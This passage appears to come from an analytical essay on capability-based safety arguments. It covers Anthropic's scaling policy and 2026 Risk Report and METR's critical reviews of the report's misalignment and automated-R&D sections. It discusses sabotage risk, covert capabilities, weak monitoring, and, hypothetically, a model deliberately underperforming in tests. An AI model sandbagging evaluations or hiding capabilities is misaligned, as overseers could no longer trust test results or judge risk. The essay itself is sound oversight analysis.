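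It doesn't eliminate inability claims either. Version 2.2 required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was far enough below the next threshold. For weapons, that threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had experts. So the developer still needs a margin, but probably has more room because the next threshold is further away.

The size of the margin depends mainly on whether the developer can respond to new evidence after release. For an API model with well-protected weights, it is reasonable to set a modest margin, retest regularly, and strengthen safeguards as soon as the results become ambiguous. For open weights, the margin has to be very large because the developer can't revise it after release.

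### Capability limits in current safety arguments

Safety margins still matter because developers still rely on inability claims, although the claims have become less certain. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic expects the case against sabotage by a misaligned model to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, then to depend more on monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

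Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still begins its eight-claim argument about misalignment with a capability claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern how well aligned the models are and how likely Anthropic is to prevent harm. The report's listed limitations include that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and that the models might recognise tests more often.

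In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

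The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the argument depended mostly on the capability claim, and better add-ons could undermine it even if the model's weights and behaviour stayed the same.

Anthropic partly controls the add-ons that matter here, since the most serious risks come from models working inside the company. Staff can limit which tools those models have and record what they do. But the company also has strong reasons to give its models the best scaffolds it can build, and its engineers may improve them between reports. If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, the results would understate its capability further, and better prompts and tools might not reveal this.

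Measuring the distance to the threshold has also become harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to establish an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged Mythos 5 likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor decisions on an open-ended research task and its progress seemed roughly in line with the trend. That judgment may well have been correct, but the margin condition needs a minimum value for *R*, which a test can't provide without an upper bound on capability.

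The same problem affects claims about automated AI research. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic wrote that month that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that the model was below the threshold but, because of this difficulty, still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

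By November the doubts had grown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) was also uncertain about the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, though it thought that model probably could not fully automate AI research.

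In an assessment dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company stated in a financial filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic was no longer waiting for a test of a current model to show that the threshold had been crossed.
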